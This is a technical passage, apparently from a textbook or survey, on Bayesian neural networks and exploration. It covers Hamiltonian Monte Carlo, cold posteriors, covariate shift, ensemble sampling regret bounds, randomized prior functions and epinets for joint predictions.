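Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) doesn't assume a shape for the posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a surface whose height is −log[p(D | w) p(w)], so probable settings lie in the valleys. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Give the ball a push of random strength and direction.
2. Simulate its path in many small steps, using the slope of the surface.
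3. Accept the end point with probability min(1, e^(−ΔH)), where ΔH is the energy that the simulation has gained through rounding its path into steps. Otherwise, stay at the starting point.

If the sampling process runs long enough, it visits settings of the weights in proportion to their posterior probability. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains that these methods need only a function proportional to the posterior, so they avoid computing the integral in the denominator of Bayes' rule.

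For *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Pavel Izmailov and three co-authors ran HMC on realistic networks, including a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on the CIFAR photographs and a CNN-LSTM text network on IMDB film reviews. They computed the gradient from the whole training set at every step. The work used 512 of Google's TPU chips and took about 60 million passes through the data. A standard ResNet-20 training run takes about 200 passes, so this was enough computation for 300,000 of them. That is impractical for deployment, but the purpose was to find out what the faster methods are approximating.

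They compared HMC with single networks, deep ensembles, mean-field variational inference and several sampling methods that estimate the slope from small batches. The results for the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, rounded to whole percentages, include:

| Method | Accuracy | Same top label as HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 90% | 94% (one chain against the others) | 71% |
| Deep ensemble | 88% | 92% | 77% |
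| Mean-field variational inference | 86% | 89% | 75% |
| Single network | 83% | 85% | 71% |

On ordinary images, HMC was the most accurate of the four methods, and the ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than variational inference's were. This is a point in favour of ensembles, which many researchers had regarded as a non-Bayesian shortcut. HMC was also the least confident, which helps on images it misclassifies but doesn't by itself make it well calibrated.

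The accuracy figures look low because the networks were trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of adding randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. A similar ResNet-20 reaches 92% in an ordinary training run with augmentation, so HMC's advantage holds only over networks that were also trained without it.

HMC may also have failed to reach the exact posterior. Separate chains gave different top labels for about 6% of test images, so none had explored the posterior completely. A forum post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, argues that the sampler did not cover the posterior properly at all. The post says the study found poor generalisation, but the sampled networks were more accurate than a conventionally trained one on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They generalised poorly on corrupted images, which can be explained without faulty sampling.

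### Directions that the data never cover

At the highest level of pixelation, HMC classified 44% of the images correctly, compared with 69% for a single MAP network. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, trace failures like this to directions in input space along which the training data never vary.

The simplest example is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black. A corner pixel's value is zero in every training image, so the weight on it doesn't affect the likelihood. If that weight is independent of the others under the prior, its posterior is the same as its prior. When a later image has noise in the corner, each sampled network multiplies the noise by a different random weight. In the MAP network the weight is zero, where the prior peaks, so the noise has no effect.

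In most networks, the random numbers don't cancel in the average, because the units output max(0, z) for an input z. They would cancel in a linear model, where the average prediction equals the MAP prediction. Suppose z is 1 on a clean image, the noise gives a corner pixel an intensity of 2, and the weight on that pixel has a standard deviation of 1. Then z has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 across the sampled networks. The unit outputs 0 in 31% of these networks, but its average output rises to 1.40, compared with 1 in the MAP network.

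Izmailov and colleagues prove the same result for any fixed linear relation among the inputs, such as two neighbouring pixels that are always equal. To test it, they added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training data varied least. The noise damaged the Bayesian average but not the MAP network, while noise along the 50 most variable directions affected both similarly. With a convolutional network and a Laplace prior, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, the Bayesian average did no better than random guessing on images corrupted by fog or altered brightness, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

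Ensembles are more robust because each member is approximately a MAP network. Weight decay removes the members' disagreement about unused weights, as in the linear model of the last section, so the ensemble is certain that corner pixels don't matter. That is correct for digits, but similar certainty could be disastrous in a reward model. If no training answer was formatted as code, weight decay makes the ensemble certain that code formatting has no effect on quality. The exact posterior remains uncertain about both corner pixels and code formatting, because an independent Gaussian prior treats them the same way.

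Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior, EmpCov, that gives the first-layer weights the covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix and ε is small. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance v, the prior variance is αv + ε, which is nearly zero for dead pixels. This prior made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles on many shifted datasets, although they still did worse than a single MAP network on images with altered contrast. The prior works by assuming that whatever never varied in training is irrelevant, whereas a pessimistic agent needs almost the opposite assumption about an untested kind of action.

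### Cold posteriors

The Gaussian prior also causes trouble on ordinary test data, according to Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They sampled from a posterior with an adjustable temperature T:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

Setting the temperature T to 1 gives the Bayesian posterior. A lower T sharpens it, as if each training example were counted 1/T times and the prior were narrower. This differs from temperature scaling, which changes a trained network's outputs. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy and calibration improved at temperatures below 0.1, and the benefit persisted down to 0.0001. At T = 1, the averaged predictions of the sampled networks were worse than those of one conventionally trained network. The improvement from lowering T is called the cold posterior effect. Wenzel and colleagues found that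 many earlier papers had also sharpened their posteriors, sometimes by mistake, and knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

Sharpening has a drastic effect on an agent that decides when to ask. In the route example, one fast choice gives odds of 3 to 1 that the operator cares about speed. At T = 0.1, the odds become 3^10, or 59,049 to 1, so the agent stops asking.

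Wenzel and colleagues first checked whether bad sampling caused the effect. On small networks with data generated from the prior, where T = 1 has to be best on average, their sampler agreed with HMC and did best at T = 1. Changing the batch size on the real tasks didn't remove the effect. They therefore suspected the prior or the likelihood.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* favours data augmentation as the explanation. Flipped and cropped copies carry extra evidence, but the likelihood still counts each image once, so sharpening the posterior may partly correct for the undercounting. Without augmentation, HMC performed close to its best at T = 1. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because Wenzel and colleagues' CNN-LSTM used none and still did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*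 (2026) cites later evidence that the effect depends on the architecture and that removing augmentation doesn't eliminate it for all models.

A wrong likelihood could have a similar result. In Laurence Aitchison's version of this argument, the error comes from how people build datasets. Suppose a dataset keeps only images on which three annotators agreed, and each annotator is independently right 80% of the time when choosing between two labels. The agreed label is then right 98% of the time. A likelihood that counts it as one annotator's opinion understates the evidence by a factor of three, which T = 1/3 would correct.

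Direct evidence supports *a poor prior* as an explanation for the cold posterior effect. When Wenzel and colleagues drew random ResNet-20s from the standard Gaussian prior, a typical network assigned nearly all images to the same few classes, which nobody would expect of photographs before seeing them. Changing the variance of the prior did not remove the effect, which grew stronger in larger networks.

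The approximation in variational inference can also make sharpening useful. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* proves that in a Gaussian setting, a suitable low temperature recovers the exact posterior's predictions. In the earlier example, T = 0.53 would reduce the variance for familiar answers from 0.38 to the correct 0.20. But it would also reduce the variance for unfamiliar answers to 0.20, when it should be 3.80. A developer who tunes the temperature on ordinary test data would see only the improvement on familiar answers.

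### Acting on an approximate posterior

Good predictions don't guarantee good exploration. In 2018, Riquelme and colleagues ran Thompson sampling with many approximate posteriors on contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some information about the situation before each choice. Several methods that had done well at prediction did badly on these bandit tasks.

Dropout, random noise in the weights and bootstrapping (training several networks on different random subsets of the data) helped on some tasks but failed on synthetic problems that required a lot of exploration. Variational inference and small-batch sampling learn the network's internal features and its uncertainty together, but an agent that must act every round has to use both before training has finished. The agent's choices determine what data it collects next, so early errors in the uncertainty can persist.

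The most reliable method used an ordinary network to learn features and exact Bayesian linear regression on its last layer to estimate uncertainty, updating the regression after every observation. The regression is exact only for the features it receives, so its uncertainty estimates don't account for the possibility that the network learned the wrong ones. A later section describes reward models that use this kind of last layer.

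van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, studied the prior in a harder setting, deep Q-learning. Here a network estimates the long-run reward of each action, and training reduces the temporal difference error, the gap between one estimate and the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Their agent sampled ten sets of weights in parallel and used them for Thompson sampling. One would expect sharpening to hurt, because an overconfident agent explores too little. Instead, lower temperatures increased the rewards on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, including the game on which the researchers had tuned the agent at T = 1. Even on Deep Sea, a test designed to require exploration, an ensemble of MAP networks did better than the posterior.

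Across 18 environments, the weights of trained agents had a distribution with much heavier tails than a Gaussian, closer to a Laplace distribution. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior, a one-line code change, improved the results at T = 1 without further tuning. A prior fitted to the weights of agents trained on other games improved them further and almost closed the gap between T = 1 and T = 0 in three games. Neither prior made much difference at T = 0, which suggests that they were correcting the posterior and not simply improving training.

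The likelihood was harder to fix. The usual choice treats temporal difference errors as Gaussian, but statistical tests rejected both Gaussian and logistic distributions in every environment. van der Vaart and colleagues therefore gave the agent a likelihood fitted to the errors of an agent already trained on the same game. With this likelihood, T = 1 beat T = 0 on every game except Asterix, where the agent learned nothing. Although this removed the cold posterior effect, all of these agents earned much less reward than those with only the improved prior. The likelihood also serves as the training loss, and a realistic one has a sharp peak that makes optimisation difficult.

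### Language models

HMC takes too much computation to run on large language models, so recent work puts a distribution only on the low-rank adapter. *Bayesian-LoRA* adds about 0.42 million parameters and 20% more computation in training, and reports up to 84% lower calibration error on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* proposes treating even fewer quantities as random. A rank-8 adapter is a sum of eight rank-one matrices, and the method learns random masks over these matrices instead of a distribution for every number in them. If each mask is either on or off, the approximate posterior contains at most 256 different models.

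These gains are mostly measured against ordinary fine-tuning, which is badly overconfident. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, say that the lack of a standard benchmark leaves it unclear where Bayesian adapters meaningfully help. Their benchmark for models that handle images and text tests calibration, robustness to shift and active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines which examples to label next. They report both failures and successes. Active learning is the most relevant test for an agent that can ask questions, because it checks whether the uncertainty leads to useful ones.

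A distribution over adapters also has the dead-pixel problem. Where fine-tuning data don't constrain the adapter, its prior determines how uncertain the model is. In the last section's linear reward model, for example, the uncertainty about code formatting depended entirely on the prior's standard deviation, s. If s is 0.5, the probability that code formatting lowers an answer's score by more than 2 points is 0.003%. If s is 2, it is 16%. Exact inference gives the correct figure for each prior, but even sixty million passes through the same data would not show which prior describes the problem. Settling that would require a better-informed prior or data that include an answer formatted as code.

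## Ensemble sampling: how many models are enough

A Thompson sampler needs only one draw from its posterior in each round, so it does not have to represent the full distribution. In *Ensemble Sampling*, Lu and Van Roy (2017) proposed keeping a fixed set of models, updating all of them after every round, and using one picked at random to choose each action. The set approximates the posterior, so it must be large enough to include the hypotheses the agent should still be testing. Theorists now know fairly precisely how large that is for linear rewards, but they know much less about the size needed for deep networks.

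### The algorithm for linear rewards

Suppose each action a is a list of d features and its average reward is θ·a, where θ is an unknown list of d weights. The reward that the agent sees also contains Gaussian noise with variance σ². The agent proceeds as follows:

1. Before the first round, it draws M sets of weights from the prior, one for each member of the ensemble.
2. In each round, it picks a member at random and takes the action that is best under that member's weights.
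3. It gives every member its own copy of the observed reward, with extra Gaussian noise of variance σ² added.
4. It refits every member to its noisy rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting draw.

Each member keeps the same noise on a given reward for the whole run. The members of a standard deep ensemble also start from different random weights, but they all fit the same labels.

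### One fit is an exact posterior draw

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the past actions and y the list of observed rewards. Suppose the prior on θ is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance s²I. The posterior is then Gaussian with

covariance C = (XᵀX/σ² + I/s²)⁻¹ and mean C(Xᵀy/σ² + μ/s²)

A member with starting draw θ₀ and added noise w minimises

‖y + w − Xθ‖²/σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²/s²

Setting the gradient to zero gives

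θ = C(Xᵀ(y + w)/σ² + θ₀/s²)

The fitted weights θ are a linear function of the Gaussian variables w and θ₀, so they are Gaussian too. Since w has mean zero and θ₀ has mean μ, the mean of θ is the posterior mean. The noise w has covariance σ²I and θ₀ has covariance s²I, so the covariance of θ is C(XᵀX/σ² + I/s²)C. The middle factor is C⁻¹, so this product equals C, the posterior covariance. The fitted weights therefore have exactly the posterior distribution.

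In the earlier reward model that scored answers by their detail, with s = 0.5 and a label noise of 1, the weight on detail has a posterior variance of 0.20 after one example. The starting draw contributes 0.16 of this and the added noise 0.04. After 100 such examples the variance is 0.0096, and 96% of it comes from the added noise. An ensemble without that noise would have a standard deviation of 0.019 instead of the correct 0.098, so an agent using it would stop exploring much too early.

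### Why a reused set drifts from the posterior

The proof assumes that X is fixed and that the random draws are independent of it. In ensemble sampling, the members choose the actions, so X depends on those draws.

In the earlier example of an old advertisement and a redesign, suppose the old one is known to be worth 0 and the redesign's value has a Gaussian prior with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The redesign then has a 16% chance of being better. Each member's estimate of the redesign's value stays at its starting draw until the website shows the redesign, so if every member starts below 0, the website never shows it. The probability of this is 42% with five members, 18% with ten and 0.6% with thirty. An exact Thompson sampler makes a fresh draw each round, so it will almost certainly show the redesign within 100 rounds.

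After 100 rounds in which the redesign was never picked, it still has a 16% chance of being better under the posterior. But the ensemble members are no longer draws from that posterior, because those 100 rounds make it almost certain that every member's estimate of the redesign's advantage is below 0.

### Bounds from 2017 to 2026

Lu and Van Roy considered a finite set of K actions. Their theorem states that if

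M ≥ (4K/ε²) log(4KT/ε³)

then ensemble sampling loses at most a fraction ε of the gap between the best and worst actions per round, on top of the regret of exact Thompson sampling over T rounds. For a fixed ε, the ensemble would need to grow only with the logarithm of T.

Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, identified an error in the last step of Lu and Van Roy's proof. Lu and Van Roy compare the ensemble with the actions that a Thompson sampler would choose given the ensemble's data, but they treat the regret of those actions as the regret of a Thompson sampler running by itself. In the advertisement example, these two regrets differ greatly if the redesign is better but the ensemble never shows it. Given the ensemble's data, a Thompson sampler would choose the redesign in 16% of rounds, however long the run. By itself, it would have tried the redesign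 early and learned its value. Qin and colleagues add that the same flaw carries over to the analysis of ensemble sampling that Phan and colleagues gave as an example for their theorems on approximate inference.

Qin and colleagues then proved a bound of their own, on Bayesian regret with K actions:

regret ≤ ι√(dT·H) + ηT√(K log(6TM)/M)

Here H is the entropy of the best action under the prior, which is at most log K, and ι and η depend on the scale of the rewards. The first term is the known bound for exact Thompson sampling. The second comes from the mismatch between the ensemble and the posterior, and shrinks as M grows. Since this term is multiplied by T, M has to reach about KT/d before the bound matches Thompson sampling's rate. An ensemble that large has a separate model for every round, which defeats the purpose of ensemble sampling because the agent no longer needs to reuse models.

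*Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári, 2023) reduced the number of members needed to about d log T, even for infinite action sets, by dropping the requirement that the ensemble resemble the posterior. Its proof requires only a fixed chance in each round of following an optimistic member, one whose highest predicted reward is at least as high as the best true reward. Following such a member either earns close to the best reward or produces data that correct the overestimate. The paper's version of the algorithm also flips the sign of the chosen member's deviation at random. The algorithm's regret is of order (d log T)^(5/2)√T, worse than Thompson sampling's by a factor of about d.

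In February 2026, Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári removed that factor without the random sign in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*. In any one direction of the feature space, the noise that each member accumulates is a random walk, and the agent's choice of action sets the size of the next step equally for all members. The choices therefore affect how far the walks have run but not which way they go, and the walks stay independent. With enough members, in every direction at least a tenth of them lie far enough out at all times. This includes opposite directions, so for any action at least a tenth of the members also estimate its reward to be at or below the true value, which a pessimistic agent would need.

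*Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, September 2026) reduces the number of members required by occasionally replacing their noise. The agent tracks the data matrix V = λI + XᵀX, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. When V has more than doubled in any direction since the last refresh, the agent discards the accumulated noise and draws new noise with covariance V. Because V at most doubles in any direction between refreshes, a smaller ensemble is enough to cover every direction. With d = 10 features and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the agent refreshes at most 102 times. If there are only K actions, a version with a slightly different refresh threshold has regret of order d√(T log K).

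The following table gives the number of members for d = 10, K = 100 and T = 1,000,000, with constants omitted:

| Analysis | Regret | Members | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Van Roy, 2017 (flawed proof) | Thompson sampling's plus a fraction ε of the reward gap per round | (K/ε²) log(KT/ε³) | 253,000 for ε = 0.1 |
| Qin and colleagues, 2022 | √(dT), averaged over the prior | KT/d | 10,000,000 |
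| Janz and colleagues, 2023 | (d log T)^(5/2)√T | d log T | 138 |
| Janz and colleagues, 2026 | d^(3/2)√T | d log T | 138 |
| Hwang and Oh, 2026 | d^(3/2)√T | d log d + d log log T | 49 |

The regret rates for 2022 and for the two 2026 results also omit logarithmic factors.

### What the constants hide

The theorems' actual conditions require far larger ensembles. For the same d and T and a failure parameter of 0.01, the 2023 theorem requires about 51,000 members, the February 2026 theorem about 368,000, and the explicit condition in Hwang and Oh's proof about 4,000.

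These are sufficient conditions, and much smaller ensembles work in simulations. Hwang and Oh tested both 2026 algorithms with 30 features over 10,000 rounds, setting the constants to 1. Their algorithm used 178 members and the other used 553, with similar regret. The February theorem would require 1.1 million members. The refreshing algorithm took 0.180 seconds and the other took 0.259 seconds.

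The regret bounds are loose as well. An agent can lose at most 2 units per round, so its total regret over a million rounds can't exceed 2 million. The 2023 bound is about 224 million, ignoring its constant, and the 2026 bound, with its logarithms included, is about 2.1 million times another unstated constant. Both bounds limit how fast regret grows in the long run, but neither guarantees anything about a run of this length.

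The theorems also apply to members that are far more spread out than the posterior. The February 2026 proof multiplies each member's deviation from the average fit by 40 times the radius of a confidence region for θ. With ten features, unit noise and a prior variance of 1/λ, the resulting standard deviation is roughly 480 to 720 times the posterior's. Agrawal and Goyal's analysis of Thompson sampling for linear bandits also inflates the posterior, but by a smaller factor. An ensemble with the same spread as the posterior may explore well, but the February 2026 proof doesn't establish this.

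### Five or ten members

Deep ensembles usually have five or ten members, and theory gives a reason to worry about so few. Janz and colleagues prove that an ensemble with at most d/2 members can have linear regret. In their example, the agent may choose any action of length at most 1, so the best action under a member's weights points in the same direction as those weights. Each member's weights start proportional to its random draw, and each update adds only multiples of actions already taken. All the agent's actions therefore stay within the space spanned by the members' starting draws.

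With five members and ten features, the agent explores at most five of the ten dimensions. For some true θ of length 1, there is at least a 50% chance that half or more of its squared length lies outside the explored space. The best action available to the agent is then worth at most 0.71, compared with 1 for the optimal action, so the agent loses at least 0.29 per round however much data it collects.

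In the theorem, d counts fixed features that the agent knows in advance, and the reward is exactly linear in them. A deep network learns its features, many of its weights have almost no effect on the output, and the agent may have only a few actions to compare. The network's parameter count is therefore not a simple substitute for d, and using it for a network with a billion weights would suggest an ensemble of at least 500 million members. The linear theory can't show whether five networks are enough.

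If a designer freezes a network and fits only its last layer, d again has a clear meaning, the width of that layer. With 4,096 features, the lower bound is 2,048 members. But the designer could calculate the exact posterior over the last layer and sample from it directly. Janz and colleagues accept that ensemble sampling has no clear advantage in linear problems and treat those problems as a test of whether the method is sound.

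Tests on small networks are more encouraging. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) simulates a bandit whose rewards come from a two-layer network with random weights. An ensemble of thirty models performed very well, beating the best-tuned schedule of random exploration. Smaller ensembles were greedier, which can help over a short run, but were prone to settle on a worse action too soon. Similarly, in the redesign example, a small ensemble avoids trying an option that is probably worse but sometimes misses one that is better.

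### Exploring over many steps

In a bandit, the agent learns about an action by trying it once. In other tasks, it may need a long sequence of actions to reach anything informative. Suppose a reward lies 20 steps from the start, each episode lasts 20 steps, and a single wrong step makes the reward unreachable. An agent that picks between two actions at random finds the reward about once in a million (2²⁰) episodes. Deep Sea, the exploration test that van der Vaart and colleagues used, is this kind of problem.

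In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), Osband, Blundell and colleagues applied the ensemble idea to such tasks. Their version of DQN, a deep Q-learning algorithm, gives the network several output heads, each with its own estimates of long-run reward. As *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) describes, each head starts from its own random weights, trains on its own random share of the data, and learns from its own estimate of later reward. The agent picks one head at the start of an episode and follows it to the end, so it can carry out a long plan instead of switching plans at every step.

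Each head must learn from its own estimate. Suppose one state always leads to another without reward, and three heads value the second state at 1, 3 and 5. If each learns from its own estimate and future rewards aren't discounted, they also value the first state at 1, 3 and 5. If all three learn from the average, they all value the first state at 3, and the uncertainty the agent needs disappears one step before the second state. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) shows that the loss used in most variational approaches to reinforcement learning has a similar fault. It trains an estimate towards an independent random target, so the best fit has zero variance even if the inference is otherwise exact.

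An idealised version of the 20-step task shows how much a consistent plan can help. Suppose each head's value estimate for the next unvisited state is equally likely to be positive or negative, and turning back is worth 0. After training, an agent following a head with a positive estimate goes straight to that state, because training propagates the value back to the start through that head's own estimates. With many heads, about every second episode reaches a new state, so the agent needs about 40 episodes instead of a million. The agent can get stuck if every head has a negative estimate for the same state. Over 20 steps, the chance of this is 47% with five heads and 2% with ten.

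Osband and colleagues (2016) claim that their algorithm learns exponentially faster than any method that explores by random single steps. It improved learning speed and total reward on most Atari games. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* notes that the share of the data each head received made no difference to performance. This suggests that the heads differed mainly because of their random starting weights, as in a deep ensemble.

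### Randomised prior functions

Random starting weights are an unreliable source of exploration. If the agent has never seen a reward, every random subset of its data contains only zero rewards, and all the heads may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited. The agent then has no reason to visit new states.

"Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning" (Osband et al., 2018) solves this by giving each member a second network, p, with random weights that never change. The member's prediction is f(x) + p(x), and training adjusts only f to make the sum fit the data. In states the agent has visited often, f learns to offset p. Elsewhere, p still affects the prediction, so some members predict a reward in states the agent has never visited.

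For linear rewards, this is equivalent to the exact posterior draw. If the fixed part has weights θ₀ and the trained part has weights v, the member's total weights are θ = θ₀ + v. A penalty on ‖v‖² is then the same as the earlier penalty on ‖θ − θ₀‖², so with noisy rewards the result has the same distribution.

The two forms differ in deep networks, and Osband and colleagues found that the separate prior network worked significantly better in deep reinforcement learning. They suggest this is partly because the starting weights no longer have to serve as both the prior and the starting point for training. A designer can then choose the scale of the prior network p to express a belief about rewards, which the initialisation of a deep ensemble doesn't allow. The scale still has to be right, and the trained network f may generalise in a way that also cancels p in unvisited states.

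### Which guarantees reach deep networks

None of the bounds in the table applies to a small ensemble of networks that learn their features while collecting their own data. Osband and colleagues' method is a neural version of randomised least-squares value iteration, which adds noise to linear value estimates. The linear algorithm has a regret bound of order √(SAT), up to logarithmic factors, for S states and A actions, but only when the agent stores a separate value for each state and action.

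One way to extend the analysis to neural networks is to consider very wide ones. The result of He et al. on infinitely wide ensembles assumes a fixed dataset, so it doesn't cover members that choose their own data. Qin et al. note that their bound extends to bandits with finitely many actions and a Gaussian-process prior, and very wide networks approximate Gaussian processes under suitable conditions. They leave the proof for networks to future work, and the bound would still require an ensemble that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

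*Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* proves a bound for networks of finite width by abandoning the ensemble. In every round, the agent draws new random weights, trains the network on all its data with a penalty for moving far from the initial function, and picks the option that the trained network rates highest. No random draw is used twice, so the agent can't get stuck with an unlucky set, but it has to train a network from scratch for every decision. The theorem covers networks with smooth activation functions and assumes that:

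- there are finitely many options and exactly one is best
- some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true reward function
- training finds the exact minimum of the loss in every round
- random initial weights land close to the true function often enough, with a probability that falls no faster than the distance to the power D

The penalty has to grow slowly over time. If it is too weak, noise in the data overwhelms the initial function. If it is too strong, the agent finds the best option only when the initial function is very close to the truth. With Gaussian initial weights, regret is at most of order √T times log T raised to a power greater than 1.5 + D/4.

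This bound is sublinear for any D, but the extra factor can be very large. For D = 10 and a million rounds, it is more than 36,000, which makes the bound larger than the number of rounds. In standard cases, D is at most the number of weights in the network. It could be much smaller, but the paper doesn't estimate it for any real network. With D = 1,000, the bound would give no useful guarantee for any run that a computer could complete.

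The paper's experiment used a network of width 32 to search a grid of 41 points for 300 rounds. In most of the ten runs the agent repeatedly chose the best point, but in some it visited that point rarely or never. These failures occurred even though the agent's network could probably represent the true function, which came from a network of the same general kind.

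## Epistemic neural networks and joint predictions

To explore well, an agent has to know which uncertainties it could resolve by trying something. The probability of a single outcome doesn't contain this information. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for every head and can choose between two coins on each of ten flips. The first coin is fair. The second has either two heads or two tails, and the agent considers these equally likely. Both coins have a 50% chance of landing heads on the next flip. But the chance of two heads in a row is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the other, and only the second coin is worth investigating. An agent that always flips the fair coin gets 5 heads on average. An agent that flips the second coin once, then stays with it after a head or switches to the fair coin after a tail, gets 7.25 on average.

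*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses these coins to explain the difference between marginal and joint predictions. A marginal prediction gives probabilities for one label, and a joint prediction for several labels together.

For two labels on the same input, the joint prediction reveals the epistemic variance from the first section. If p is the unknown probability of a head, the chance of two heads is

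E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p)

In the first section, two networks gave probabilities of 0.95 and 0.25 that an annotator would prefer the legal argument. Their joint prediction that two annotators would both prefer it is the average of 0.95² and 0.25², or 0.4825. Treating the two labels as independent, each with the average probability of 0.6, gives 0.36. The difference, 0.1225, is the epistemic variance.

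### Why good marginal predictions are not enough

Joint log-loss measures the quality of a joint prediction as −ln P̂(y₁, …, y_τ), where P̂(y₁, …, y_τ) is the probability the network gave to the τ labels that occurred. On one flip of the second coin, any predictor that assigns 50% to each side has a loss of 0.69. On ten flips, a predictor that assigns 50% to all heads and 50% to all tails still has a loss of 0.69, while one that treats the flips as independent has a loss of 6.93.

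Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, show that the difference matters for decisions. In one of their examples, a service recommends two films to a customer and wants her to enjoy at least one. She is equally likely to be either of two types:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A enjoys it | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Type B enjoys it | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
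| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

A service that has only the averages recommends films 3 and 4, and 13% of customers enjoy neither. Films 1 and 2 would have pleased almost everyone.

Perfect marginal predictions can be useless. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves this with a family of problems. In the simplest case, two labels are each equally likely to be heads or tails, and they always agree. The agent guesses both labels and earns 1 if exactly one guess is right, so it could earn 1 every time by guessing heads for one and tails for the other. An agent that knows each label's probabilities but treats the labels as independent values every pair of guesses at 0.5, so it chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average.

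Good joint predictions guarantee good decisions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the τ labels, Wen and colleagues prove that an agent loses at most √(2·KL) compared with one that has the exact posterior. KL is the expected divergence between the exact joint prediction and the agent's. A divergence of 0.005 limits the loss to 0.1, but at 0.5 or more the bound gives no guarantee, because it is at least 1 and the loss can never exceed 1.

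They also bound the regret of a form of Thompson sampling with K yes-or-no options over T rounds:

regret ≤ √(½KT log K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε))T

The first term is the bound for exact Thompson sampling. In the second, ε limits the divergence of the agent's joint prediction for τ future outcomes of every option. This term is proportional to T, so it stays small only if τ is very large. With ten options, the agent would have to predict 500,000 outcomes of each option jointly to bring K/√(2τ) down to 0.01 per round. At τ = 10, the length that Osband and colleagues test, K/√(2τ) is 2.24 per round, which is more than an agent can lose. The case for testing ten labels at a time therefore depends on experiments.

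An agent can need joint information even if only its marginal predictions matter. Suppose a network discards each observation after updating on it. After one head, its predicted probability of heads should rise from 50% to 100% for the second coin but stay at 50% for the fair one. If the network stores only the 50% prediction for each coin, it lacks the information to determine which update is correct. Wen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for agents that update incrementally.

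### The epistemic index

An epistemic neural network computes f(x, z), where x is the input and the epistemic index z is a random draw from a fixed distribution. Its joint prediction for several inputs is the average over z of the product

p(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × p(y_τ | x_τ, z)

All the labels share the same z, so their errors can be correlated. The network represents the fair coin by outputting 50% for every z, and the other coin by outputting 100% for half the values of z and 0% for the rest.

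A deep ensemble is an epistemic neural network in which z is the number of a randomly chosen member. A Bayesian neural network also fits the definition, with z determining the draw of the weights. But some epistemic neural networks are not Bayesian neural networks. If the base network computes w·x, its output at x = 0 is 0 for any weights, so no distribution over w can express uncertainty there. An epistemic neural network can express it by adding a multiple of z to the output.

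### Building an epinet

Osband and colleagues propose the epinet, a small network that adds an epistemic index to an existing model. It has four parts:

1. The base network μ produces an ordinary prediction μ(x). The epinet reads its features φ(x), usually the activity of the last hidden layer.
2. A "stop gradient" makes training treat those features as fixed numbers when it adjusts the epinet, so the epinet's errors don't alter the base network. Osband and colleagues found that this made good performance on new data more reliable.
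3. The learnable part σᴸ takes the features and z, and starts with outputs close to zero.
4. The prior part σᴾ is a fixed random network, like the prior functions in the last section, that also takes z as an input.

The complete prediction is

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σᴸ(φ(x), z) + σᴾ(φ(x), z)

In practice, the prior part often reads the raw input as well as the features or in place of them.

Suppose z is a single standard normal number, and the prior part adds 0.8z to the score of any answer formatted as code. If the training data contain many such answers with consistent labels, the learnable part learns to output about −0.8z for them, so the total barely varies with z. If the data contain no such answers or anything similar, the learnable part stays near zero and the score has a standard deviation of about 0.8, which the designer chose.

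The base network runs only once per input, however many values of z the agent tries. In tests on ImageNet, z had 30 components, the learnable part had one hidden layer of 50 units, and 1,000 draws took less than half of the total computation. But if the base network gives a familiar and an unfamiliar answer the same features, the learnable part can't distinguish them and may remove uncertainty about both.

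### Why an ordinary loss can work

Osband and colleagues trained the epinet with ordinary log-loss, which scores one label at a time. This can still produce useful joint predictions because each z has its own prior function and the network has to fit the whole dataset for every z. As in the last section, the resulting functions agree where there are data and can differ elsewhere.

A theorem shows that this reasoning is exactly right in a special case. The true function is linear with Gaussian weights, the labels have Gaussian noise of variance σ², and all parts of the epinet are linear. Training minimises

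(f(xᵢ, z) − yᵢ − σcᵢ·z)²

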